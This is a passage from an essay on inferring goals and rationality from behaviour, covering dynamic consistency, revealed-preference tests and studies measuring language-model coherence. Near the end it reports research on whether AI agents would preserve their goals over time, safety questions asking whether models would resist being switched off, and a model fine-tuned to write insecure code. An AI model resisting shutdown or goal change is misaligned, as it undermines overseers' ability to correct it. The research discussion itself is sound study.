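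Biechy and colleagues proved that, for a fixed bias of this kind, her visits follow the same probabilities as those of an unbiased woman in a town where the true figures are 90% and 70%. This assumes that both women start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. If the observer doesn't know how good the cafés are, he can never tell from her visits whether she is biased.

An observer has a better chance of detecting confirmation bias, in which a person discounts evidence against what she already believes. He could arrange for her favourite café to serve her nothing but bad tea. An unbiased customer would eventually leave, while one with a strong enough confirmation bias would probably stay. The same test can fail to detect a fixed bias, such as a tendency to overlook some good cups. If that is her only bias, a long run of bad cups will seem the same to her as to anyone else.

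The experiment works because the observer already knows a lot about how she learns and assumes that she prefers good tea. Otherwise he could explain her loyalty by saying that she likes bad tea. So the experiment doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The policy in their theorem already includes what she would do in any such experiment.

Sometimes we can reasonably claim to know the goal. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional tennis players wanted to win each game. The researchers could then infer what the players believed about their chances from the directions of their serves. In the same way, an observer might study how someone plans when her goal is obvious and use what he learns when it is not. He would have to assume that she plans similarly in both cases, which her behaviour in the first case cannot prove.

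In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) compare such assumptions to the labelled examples people use to train a program. One of their assumptions is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry with you, and that this is a bad thing. They also claim that an observer who knows a person's planner and policy can deduce her goals. This is true only if her goals affect what she does. If she takes tea purely from habit, we cannot learn from the habit which drink she would like. Gorman and Armstrong deal with this by setting aside preferences that would not affect anyone's actions under any circumstances.

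Evidence from inside the agent can help where behaviour cannot. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. Her hand would lose only if Bob held two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will.

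Now suppose Alice is a program and we can read her code. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The first version wants money and the second wants Bob to win, but we can conclude this only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. A programmer may have labelled it accurately, but a human brain has no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to find out what each state represents.

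### Whether the theorem refutes joint attribution

Davidson and Lewis thought that an interpreter attributes goals and rationality together. Their principles of charity include assumptions about what people are likely to believe and want, which count against the tea-hater before anyone observes her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's results would refute Davidson and Lewis if they had relied only on behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that interpreters need further assumptions. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation. The theorem is therefore compatible with joint attribution, but it shows how much such attribution depends on charity.

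Evolution can't justify those assumptions against a complete reversal, because natural selection wouldn't eliminate someone who had the opposite goals and always chose as badly as possible for achieving them. A woman who hated food and always did the opposite of what she wanted would eat well and live as long as anyone else.

A better reply is that she doesn't really hate food. On many views of the mind, a state counts as a desire for something partly because it tends to lead a person to get it. If a state reliably leads a woman to tea, it would then be a desire for tea, and calling it an aversion would only change the label. This reply is convincing against complete reversals, and it explains why a goal that never affects behaviour seems strange. But it gives little help with ordinary disagreements, in which both explanations include recognisable desires and believable mistakes.

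Allais's lotteries are an example. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found that people disagreed about which choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Two interpreters might watch someone take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the riskier gamble in the second. One accepts the independence axiom and thinks she wants money and has made a mistake. The other rejects the axiom and thinks she has chosen sensibly, because she also wants to avoid the disappointment of missing a sure prize. They could agree about every choice she would make and still disagree about what she wants.

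## Whether an agent's goals must agree over time

The two interpreters of Allais's lotteries disagree about what a person wants, but both assume that she wants the same thing in each choice. If she makes the choices a year apart, she may have changed her mind in between. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but has since lost all interest in music and now wants to study particle physics. Few people would say that she has contradicted herself.

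The axioms of expected utility theory can't show whether a change like this is a mistake, because they apply only to preferences held at one time. Criticising the change requires a further principle, which economists call dynamic consistency. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, defines it as a requirement to carry out the plan one adopted, unless one has learned something new or slipped up. Hammond and Zank (2013), in *Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty*, include it among the assumptions about behaviour over time from which they try to derive the usual axioms.

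The definition has to mention the plan the person actually adopted. The economist Peter Hammond also used a weaker notion, which counts choices as consistent if they carry out some plan, whether or not the person adopted it. According to Lotito, every series of choices passes that test. A man who resolves to quit smoking on Friday but smokes all that day has still carried out the plan of smoking on Friday. Similarly, Shah's robot maximised a utility function that favoured its own twitches.

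### Strotz on rewards that lose value with distance

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) asked whether a person who makes the best plan for her future spending will stick to it if nothing surprises her. He concluded that she generally won't, because of the way people discount the future. For example, she might care more or less about drinking champagne next September 26 because of how far away the date is, or because it is her birthday. As the date approaches, the distance shrinks, but the importance of the birthday stays the same.

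Suppose a woman counts any reward that comes after today at half its value, no matter how long the delay. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, she takes the 10, because the 15 count as only 7.5. If she considers the same choice a week ahead, both rewards are in the future and count as 5 and 7.5, so she plans to wait for the 15. But when the day arrives, she takes the 10, even though she has learned nothing new and still discounts the same way.

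Strotz proved that a person of this general kind is sure to avoid such reversals only if she discounts at a constant rate, meaning that each extra day of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. The weight of a reward t days away is then kᵗ for some fixed number k. The table compares the woman with two people who discount this way.

| How the person discounts | Choice on the day (10 now or 15 tomorrow) | Same choice seen a week ahead |
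|---|---|---|
| Counts anything later than today at half | 10 against 7.5 | 5 against 7.5 |
| Halves the value for each day of delay | 10 against 7.5 | 0.078 against 0.059 |
| Multiplies the value by 0.8 for each day of delay | 10 against 12 | 2.10 against 2.52 |

The second person always prefers the 10 and the third always prefers the 15. Consistency is therefore different from patience. Strotz acknowledged that a consistent planner can be less thrifty than an inconsistent one.

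Strotz didn't think the reversal itself was irrational. In his view, it would be irrational to follow yesterday's plan merely because it was best yesterday, though it is rational to try today to control what one does tomorrow. The mistake is to ignore this conflict, as the people Strotz called spendthrifts do when they make plans they won't follow.

Someone who foresees the conflict can commit herself in advance. A week ahead, the woman expects to take the 10, which she now values at 5, so she would give up almost 5 of the 15 units to make sure she waits. She could instead promise a friend 3 units if she takes the 10. On the day, taking it would leave her with 7, which is less than the 7.5 at which she values waiting, so she waits and owes nothing. Strotz thought people joined Christmas savings clubs for this reason, despite the low interest, and he had his own nine-month salary spread over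 twelve months.

He explained that uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities keeps people from binding themselves more often. People will also give something up to keep their options open, as the diner did when she chose a restaurant with both salad and steak.

### Hammond's potential addict

If she can't bind herself, she can still choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz called this consistent planning. Hammond illustrated it in 1976 with a man who is considering an addictive drug. He would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer continuing to stopping. Lotito uses the example to compare three ways of choosing:

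- A naive chooser starts, intending to stop. He changes his mind and becomes an addict.
- A foresighted chooser, whom Hammond called "sophisticated", realises that he won't stop. That leaves addiction or abstinence, so he never starts.
- A resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned, although by then he would prefer to continue.

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice, which gives the best result by the man's original ranking but requires him to act against his preferences at the time. Strotz considered this irrational. A man who can simply stop may also never have been at risk of addiction.

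The naive chooser seems to have made the clearest mistake, since he ends up with what he originally wanted least. But the example leaves out how he ranks addiction against abstinence once he is addicted. If he wishes he had never started, he has failed by both his earlier and his later standards, whereas if he is glad he started, he has failed only by his earlier ones.

A person can also abandon a plan without any change in her tastes or in the distance of the rewards. Howard Raiffa showed this using Allais's lotteries, and his argument also applies to the 100 tickets. Suppose the organisers first announce whether the winning ticket is one of the 66 that pay the same under either option. If it isn't, 34 tickets remain, and the woman chooses between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 of them. The 66 tickets pay $2,400 in one version and nothing in the other. With the usual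 preferences, she plans to take the certain money in the first version and the gamble in the second. But after the announcement she faces the same choice in both, so if she considers only what she can still win, she will choose the same way both times and abandon one of her plans.

Shefrin (2025) classes procrastination and abandoned plans about risk as dynamic inconsistency, and notes that people appear to change their minds in both cases. Raiffa's example shows why an observer shouldn't infer a new goal from a new choice. The woman may have wanted the same things all along. One of them was to avoid the disappointment of missing a sure prize, which mattered only when one of the prizes was sure.

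### Whether only present goals count

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a view he called the present-aim theory. In its simplest form, it says that a person has most reason to do whatever best serves her current goals. Past goals don't count, and future goals count only if she now cares about satisfying them. On this view, Blandine should study physics, even if she spent ten years wanting to be a musician.

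Parfit also imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and, as a socialist, wants to give the land to the peasants. Because he expects to lose his ideals, he signs a document that will give the land away and asks his wife never to let him revoke it. According to the present-aim theory, the young man is right to bind himself, and the older man may be right to try to undo the commitment. Strotz reached the same conclusions about spending plans.

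The theory is easy to apply when goals change, because it treats no change of goals as irrational. Its weakness is that it seems to let people treat their future selves very badly. If a young man cares nothing about his old age, the simple version gives him no reason to save for it. Parfit considered a critical version that rules out some goals as irrational, but an observer can use it only if he has a view about which goals those are.

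Letting the later self decide instead, because she has to live with the results, doesn't always work. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Cheragh could write a novel that would meet her present standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had written it. Her later self will therefore disapprove of either choice.

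Deborah has the opposite problem. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer around the age of forty. She could avoid the risk by waiting three months, and she would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for the healthy child she could have had. Her later approval is a poor reason to conceive now, because conceiving now is what would cause it.

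Strotz doubted there was a general answer to whose preferences should prevail. He compared a person over time to a family in which the eldest brother controls the income from an estate until he dies, when the next brother takes over. Still, he suggested trusting people's judgement when all the dates involved are some way off. That would favour waiting for the 15 units, since neither reward is immediate when the choice is made a week ahead. His suggestion doesn't settle the nobleman's case, because the nobleman and his older self disagree about who should own the land, however distant the date.

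### Pettigrew's weights

In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew mentions that he spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He concluded that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. To evaluate an outcome, he takes a weighted average of the utilities that his past, present and future selves assign to it. He then calculates expected utility in the ordinary way, using his current beliefs about what is likely to happen.

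Suppose a woman's present self values option A at 10 and option B at 6, and her later self values them at 2 and 8. If the present self has a weight of w and the later self has the rest, the values are

A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

B: 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

A is better only if 10w is greater than 6, so the present self's weight has to exceed 0.6.

| Weight of the present self | Value of A | Value of B |
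|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |

A weight of 1 gives the same answer as the present-aim theory. The sums also require a common scale for the two selves, which is as hard to find as one for the diner's possible tastes.

According to *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022), Pettigrew thinks rationality requires little more than that the weights a person gives to her different selves add up to one, though some weights are more reasonable than others. He borrows from Parfit the idea that a person is more closely connected to those of her other selves who share more of her memories and values. She should give more weight to selves whose outlook is closer to her present one, because this protects her from alienation and stops her from abandoning her values as soon as others would be easier to satisfy. Pettigrew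 also gives weight to past selves if the person now benefits from sacrifices they made.

One of Pettigrew's examples is Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to do so now, but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money, because Fernando is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired self.

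Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, Fernanda should commit herself to the portraits. Burri thinks she could at least as reasonably side with her retired self, whose values seem morally better. Pettigrew's theory could allow this by giving extra weight to better values. But then the weights depend on what is worth valuing, and the part of the theory that concerns rationality alone doesn't determine what either of them should do. Burri doesn't expect any decision theory to do much better.

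Her objection is convincing as a complaint about guidance. It also limits what an observer can criticise, because if the woman may choose any weights, he can't fault her for choosing either A or B. He could still fault her for choosing an option worth 5 to her present self and 1 to her later self, because both selves prefer A.

Weights based on closeness can also bring the reversals back. Suppose the woman gives a weight of 0.7 to whichever self is making the decision. Now, A is worth 7.6 and B is worth 6.6, so she chooses A. Later, when the other self has that weight, A is worth 4.4 and B is worth 7.4, so she would switch to B if she could.

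A trader could profit from this. If she starts with B, he can charge her a small fee to swap it for A and later charge her another to swap back. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* describes one proposed remedy, *effective consistency*, which is a solution that the agent does not revise over time. It can make people with changing tastes less vulnerable to such sure losses. Foresight would also protect her, since she would refuse the first swap if she knew she would reverse it.

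Pettigrew denies that being exploitable makes a person irrational. Two flatmates who take turns paying an electrician to move the same lamp illustrate why. Each can have consistent preferences, even though both would save money if they agreed where to put it. Similarly, a person who changes her goals can have consistent preferences at each time and still lose money by undoing her earlier choices. Unlike the flatmates, though, she can often predict what her later self will do, and she bears the whole loss herself.

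### Whether a rational agent would preserve its goals

Researchers in AI safety have asked whether a rational agent would keep the same goals over time. Ngo pointed out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to have the same utility function tomorrow as today. A commenter replied that an agent that foresees a change in its goals can do better by making a deal with its later self to merge their utility functions. Ngo hadn't considered this reply, though he thought the issue was minor for his argument.

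The reply is plausible when each self controls something the other cares about. Suppose an agent makes one decision today and another after its goals have changed. Each time, it can suit itself or compromise:

| Decision | Value to the present self | Value to the later self |
|---|---|---|
| Today: suit itself | 4 | 0 |
| Today: compromise | 3 | 3 |
| Later: suit itself | 0 | 4 |
| Later: compromise | 3 | 3 |

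If each self pursues only its own goals, each gets a total of 4, but if both compromise, each gets 6. The agent therefore does worse by both sets of goals if its selves can't agree, so it has a reason to adopt a merged set now and keep it.

However, the later self decides second. Once the present self has compromised, the later self can get a total of 7 by suiting itself, leaving the present self with 3. A foresighted agent will expect this and refuse to compromise, unless it can bind its later self or is capable of resolute choice. If it can bind its later self completely, it can serve its present goals even better by suiting itself today and forcing the later self to compromise, which gives the present self 7 and the later self 3.

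The commenter's argument applies only when there is something to trade and the agent has enough control to enforce a deal, so it doesn't show that changing goals is always a mistake. It also leaves the terms of the deal open. Merging the utility functions means choosing weights, and several choices could leave both selves better off than no deal.

An agent often has a simpler reason to preserve its goals. A later self with different goals will probably do less to achieve the present ones. But this depends on what the present goals are. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and wishes he valued it slightly less. His friend Gail strikes the balance he would like, and he expects that spending more time with her would move his preferences towards hers. If Giang avoided Gail to protect his preference for seriousness, he would frustrate his wish to value it less. Thoma's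 argument about stable dispositions gives people who want stability a reason to resist such changes, but neither they nor people like Giang have to follow the others' example.

### Judging a series of choices

A person can go wrong over time even if her preferences never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how a series of choices can serve someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. The standard example is Quinn's self-torturer, who keeps accepting money to turn up an electric current running through his body. Brian Hedden has defended a view called time-slice rationality, on which all the requirements of rationality apply to a person at a single time, so we can't criticise the series as a whole.

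Chrisoula Andreou rejects this view in *Choosing Well* (2023). Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences* that Andreou thinks cyclic preferences can be rational, but that people who have them must sometimes act against them. People also sort their options into categories such as "terrible", "good" and "great". No single notch clearly takes the self-torturer from a good life to a worse category, but the whole series takes him to a terrible one. Andreou concludes that a series of choices shouldn't leave someone in a worse category than she could have reached, unless something unexpected happens.

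Thoma agrees that judging the whole series helps, but doubts that Andreou needs the categories. She offers a rule that uses only preferences. Option A "covers" option B if a person prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything she likes less than B. The rule forbids the person to make a series of choices that will foreseeably leave her with a covered option.

The woman who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples could end up with any of the three fruits, or with apples and one cent less. Apples cover apples with one cent less, because she prefers apples both to that outcome and to bananas, the only outcome she likes less than it. Nothing covers any of the three fruits. Cherries don't cover apples, for example, because although she prefers cherries to apples, she doesn't prefer them to bananas, which she likes less than apples. The rule therefore allows her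 to end up with any of the fruits, but not to lose a cent for nothing.

This solves a problem that the money pump left open, since whichever outcome the agent got, she could have had another that she preferred. However, Thoma treats people's attitudes to particular features of their options as the ultimate standard, as she did in her dissertation. She adds that people can make mistakes when they sort options into Andreou's categories, just as they can when they form preferences.

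Neither Andreou's principle nor Thoma's rule determines whose preferences or categories to use when a person's goals change. A covers B on the earlier self's ranking, and B covers A on the later self's. But if the woman starts with B, pays to exchange it for A and pays again to change it back, both selves would have preferred B without the fees to B with them, so an observer can criticise the series of trades without deciding which self matters more. A defender of time-slice rationality could still reply that her only mistake was the first payment, if she could have foreseen the second.

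## What tests of consistency measure in people and AI systems

To fault a series of choices, an observer usually has to assume that the person's goals stayed the same throughout. The observer may also need to know something about those goals, if only that the person prefers more money to less. Economists make both kinds of assumption when they test whether people choose consistently, and AI researchers make similar ones when they test language models.

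### A shopper who fails the test

Suppose tomatoes cost $1 each and onions $2 each on Monday, and a shopper buys 2 tomatoes and 4 onions. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 tomatoes and 2 onions.

| | Cost of 2 tomatoes and 4 onions | Cost of 4 tomatoes and 2 onions |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | $10 (she buys this) | $8 |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | $8 | $10 (she buys this) |

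Suppose a shopper buys 2 tomatoes and 4 onions on Monday and 4 tomatoes and 2 onions on Tuesday, and each day the other basket is cheaper. On Monday she could have spent her $10 on 4 tomatoes and 3 onions, which is Tuesday's basket with an extra onion. If she always likes an extra vegetable of either kind, her choice implies that she prefers Monday's basket to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have bought 3 tomatoes and 4 onions, which is Monday's basket with an extra tomato. By the same reasoning, she prefers Tuesday's basket to Monday's, and no single ranking allows both.

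Her purchases violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference, usually called GARP. A basket x is directly revealed preferred to a basket y if she bought x when y cost no more. It is revealed preferred to y if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y, perhaps through other baskets. GARP requires that if xⁱ is revealed preferred to xʲ, then

pʲ · xʲ ≤ pʲ · xⁱ

where pʲ stands for the prices at which she bought xʲ. In other words, she must not have bought the less preferred basket when the preferred one was strictly cheaper.

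The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), there is a utility function under which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford. Conversely, a buyer who always maximises one utility function, and would always be happier with more of something, will satisfy GARP. An economist can therefore test whether one ranking could explain all of a buyer's purchases without knowing the ranking.

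For example, suppose she was making soup on both days and wanted two onions for every tomato. Then her Monday basket was the best she could afford, but on Tuesday she would have spent her $10 on 2½ tomatoes and 5 onions. She couldn't have afforded that basket on Monday, when it would have cost $12.50, so her Monday purchase doesn't show whether she likes it less, and the two purchases would satisfy GARP.

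Afriat's utility function is also continuous, always rises with the quantity of goods, and is concave, which roughly means that extra goods never become more valuable as she gets more of them. Her real preferences may not have these properties. Choi, Kariv and colleagues point out in *Who Is (More) Rational?* that if any utility function explains purchases made at fixed prices, one with these properties will too, so her purchases give no evidence that her preferences lack them.

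The argument that the shopper is inconsistent assumes she wants more of the goods. Suppose she has six rabbits, wants one vegetable for each, and does not care which vegetables they are or what she spends. Both baskets contain six vegetables, so she got what she wanted on both days. Her choices would also be consistent if she were indifferent between all options, as with Ngo's traveller. When people choose from a short list of baskets instead of anything they can afford, the test needs a stronger assumption, because a slightly better basket may not be on the list. *GARP for Kids* therefore uses a version of Afriat's theorem that assumes more of any good is always better.

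The argument also depends on her having the same preferences on both days. If she made soup on Monday and a sauce that needs two tomatoes for every onion on Tuesday, then each day she bought the ingredients for as much of that day's dish as she could make for $10. A single purchase cannot violate GARP, so if her tastes may change between Monday and Tuesday, each day has to be tested separately and neither can show a violation.

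An exact test doesn't distinguish a slip of a few cents from a gross mistake, so economists also measure how serious a violation is. They usually use Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. It counts the basket a shopper chose as directly revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The score is the largest e at which no violation remains.

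When e is 0.9, we treat the shopper as if she had spent $9 each day. The other basket still cost less than that, so the violation remains. When e is 0.8, we treat her as if she had spent $8, exactly what the other basket cost. That basket is no longer strictly cheaper, so the violation disappears. Her score is therefore 8/10 = 0.8.

Another measure of the violation is how much a trader could earn from it. A trader able to buy at Tuesday's prices could get her Monday basket for $8 and sell it to her for $10. He could make another $2 by buying her Tuesday basket at Monday's prices and selling it to her on Tuesday, for a total profit of $4. Whether she has lost anything by her own standards again depends on whether she wanted the same things on both days.

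### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested 1,182 adults in this way, using an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one. The computer showed the possible divisions as a straight line, whose slope set how many red points the participant gave up for each extra blue one. Only the points in one account counted for the round, and that account was chosen at random with equal chances. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid the participant a euro for every four points that counted in it.

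The scores averaged 0.881, so the typical participant was somewhat more consistent than our shopper. Choi and colleagues found that 269 people (22.8%) had no violations and 45.2% scored above 0.95. The economist Hal Varian had suggested 0.95 as a threshold, but there is no natural cutoff for being consistent enough. The score also depends heavily on a person's worst violation, so one large mistake can lower it more than many small ones.

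A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced the standard check, which is to calculate how often random choices would fail. Suppose our shopper had chosen at random how to spend her $10 each day. On Monday she could buy from 0 to 5 onions. Only baskets with more than 3⅓ onions, a third of her possible choices, would have cost less than $10 on Tuesday. Likewise, a third of her possible Tuesday choices would have cost less than $10 on Monday. She violates GARP only if she picks a basket that would have been cheaper on the other day both times, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. She would pass eight times out of nine, so we would learn very little about her from a pass.

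The Dutch experiment was much more demanding. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random in all 25 rounds, and every one of them violated GARP. Their average score was 0.659, and only about 5% scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants. This is strong evidence that the participants' consistency was not due to chance.

*Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) proposes a statistical test that starts from the hypothesis that a consumer behaves randomly, and counts her as approximately maximising utility only if the data give good reason to reject it. Under the older approach, someone who had made only two purchases would usually count as consistent for lack of evidence against her.

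A participant in this experiment can choose consistently and still choose badly. Suppose she always puts all her points in the blue account. She gets a perfect consistency score of 1, because her choices maximise the number of blue points. But on some lines she could have at most 50 blue points or 100 red ones, so by choosing blue she takes an even chance of 50 points when she could have had an even chance of 100. Choi and colleagues treat such choices as errors whatever a person's attitude to risk.

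They detect these errors by adding a mirror image of each choice, as if the participant had also made that choice with the two colours swapped. In this example, the mirror image is a choice of 50 red points from a line that offers at most 100 blue or 50 red. On each line, the choice she made on the other would have cost only half as much, so the score for this pair is 0.5. When Choi and colleagues added the mirror images, the average score for the whole sample fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

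The lower figure is a better measure of how well people chose, but only if we assume they didn't care about the colours. That is safe to assume when the accounts are equally likely to pay and differ in nothing else, but it is still an assumption about what participants want, like the one Bhattacharyya and colleagues needed to interpret the party guest's choice of fruit.

The inconsistent participants' behavior is harder to explain. Choi and colleagues mention several possible causes, including slips with the mouse, misleading ways of thinking about the problem, and simple rules that people adopt because the best choice is hard to work out. They also allow for a hidden factor that affects preferences. If it stays fixed, the choices will still satisfy GARP. For example, someone who always hates the disappointment of getting the smaller of two amounts can pass. If the factor changes between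 rounds, a person's choices may be inconsistent even though each one suited her at the time.

Such changes seem less likely in one short experiment than over years of shopping, but Kopylov (2019) cites evidence that preferences can vary persistently even over short periods. The best reason to think that low scores partly reflect poor decisions is Choi and colleagues' finding that a score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth. The relationship hardly changed when they took account of income, education and other likely influences. Changing goals could also explain this, since people who keep changing their minds about what they want may find it harder to save.

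### Allowing more than one goal

If a test allows tastes to change before every purchase, no series of purchases can fail it. A useful test has to limit the changes. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, do this by counting the preference orderings needed to explain a person's choices.

One test assumes that an observer knows what a person would choose from every possible menu made from N options. The observer looks for a set of strict rankings of the options such that each choice is the best available according to at least one of them. If one ranking is enough, the person is rational in the usual sense. The more rankings the observer needs, the less informative the explanation is. The method allows the person's tastes to differ from one menu to another without explaining why.

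N − 1 orderings are always enough to explain choices among N options. Suppose a diner chooses among fish, steak, pasta and salad, and doesn't choose salad when all four are available. Three orderings can explain her choices. Each puts a different one of fish, steak and pasta first, and all three put salad second. If she chooses fish, steak or pasta from some menu, the ordering with that dish first explains her choice. If she chooses salad, at least one other dish must be missing. If steak is missing, for instance, salad is the best available dish on the steak ordering.

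With four dishes, there are 20,736 different ways to choose one dish from every possible menu. Three rankings of the dishes are enough to explain any of them, including choices made by rolling a die. So an observer learns nothing about a diner by finding that three rankings explain all of the diner's choices.

Explaining someone's choices with fewer orderings is more impressive, at least when there are many options. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the proportion of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 orderings approaches zero. If two orderings explain all of someone's choices among a hundred dishes, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

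But the number of orderings needed to explain a person's choices need not equal the number of goals the person has. The choices of Luce and Raiffa's diner require two orderings, one for menus that include frogs' legs and one for the rest, although all he ever wants is a good meal. The frogs' legs only change what he believes about the kitchen. Another of Sen's examples is a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If there are N slices, his choices require log₂N orderings, rounded up, which is three for eight slices. The obvious explanation is that he has one steady goal, to get a large slice without seeming greedy. Kalai and colleagues accept this point and agree with Sen that an observer who knows a person's motives should include them in the description of the options.

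Their count also ignores when each choice happened. To account for changes of taste over time, we could require each ordering to cover an unbroken period. Suppose our shopper buys ingredients once a day for ten days. If one ordering explains the first five baskets and another explains the last five, we can reasonably think she changed recipes once. If the two orderings have to alternate every day, we need nine changes, and it becomes more plausible that she has no settled recipe or is shopping carelessly. We can't tell from the purchases alone how many changes are too many.

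### The share of a model's errors that is random

Someone testing a language model can ask it the same question many times, which is difficult with people because they remember their answers. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated questioning to study whether a model that does something its developers didn't intend is consistently pursuing the wrong goal or behaving erratically.

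The researchers tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from the first half of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems that models solved by editing code, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would resist being switched off. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function.

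They divided each model's error into two parts. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. They call the share due to variance *error-incoherence*:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

One test of consistency divides a model's total variance across a set of questions by its total error. A score of 0 means the model always errs in the same way, and a score of 1 means its errors follow no consistent pattern.

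Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning, even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which differed little in accuracy. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

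Measuring bias means comparing the average answer with a correct one, so Hägele and colleagues used tasks that have correct answers. When they let models answer the safety questions in their own words, they measured only how much the answers varied.

The choice of target matters a great deal. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data and derived a simple approximation for questions that a model answers with a single letter. Let p_g be the share of answers that match the target and p_m the share that match the model's most common answer. Then

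error ≈ (1 − p_g)L, bias² ≈ (p_m − p_g)L, variance ≈ (1 − p_m)L

where L is a constant of about 27.6. It cancels out when we divide, so error-incoherence is roughly (1 − p_m)/(1 − p_g).

Suppose a model answers A nine times and B once, so that p_m is 0.9. If A is the target, p_g is also 0.9, and error-incoherence is 0.1/0.1 = 1.0. If B is the target, p_g is 0.1, and error-incoherence is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. The ten answers are the same in both cases. The formula has this feature partly because it averages the logarithms of probabilities, which nearly eliminates every answer but the most common one. But a second formula that Hägele and colleagues used, the Brier score, averages the probabilities themselves and gives a similar contrast. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the answers are, is the same whatever the target:

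| Measure for nine answers A and one answer B | A is the target | B is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence, approximation above | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Error-incoherence, Brier score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Entropy of the answers | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Graham and colleagues object that a model can look less coherent simply because it gets more questions right. Suppose two models each answer one question correctly nine times out of ten. On a second question, the weaker model gives the same wrong answer ten times and the stronger one is always right. Only one of the weaker model's 11 errors departs from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 0.09. The stronger model's only error departs from its usual answer, so it scores 1.0, although the two models vary their answers equally often.

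Four other measures were also applied to the original data for the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families: the entropy of the answers, how often two answers to a question disagreed, how often an answer differed from the most common one, and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. On each family's hardest general-knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, but error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in two of the three families.

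Hägele and colleagues partly answer Graham and colleagues' criticism in their paper. They define error-incoherence as a share of the error and state that it can rise while the total error falls. A model that is right nine times out of ten makes only random errors, so a score of 1.0 describes its errors correctly. They also report similar results when models gave probabilities for every option, a format to which the approximation above does not apply. The criticism is therefore convincing against the view that a high score means a model is erratic overall, but it doesn't refute the claim that a larger share of the remaining errors is random.

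The score is also weak evidence about goals in either direction. A model that makes only occasional mistakes may be pursuing the goal of answering correctly very well. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a science question has probably learned a falsehood, so its bias need not come from pursuing the wrong goal.

Graham and colleagues propose a measure of consistency that needs no target. They asked models 175 questions, 20 times each, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort the answers to each question into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They then calculated the entropy of the answers' distribution across those positions. Sixteen widely used models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, equivalent to about 1.06 equally common positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 that earlier researchers had trained to write insecure code scored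 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When asked who it was, that model gave five incompatible descriptions of itself.

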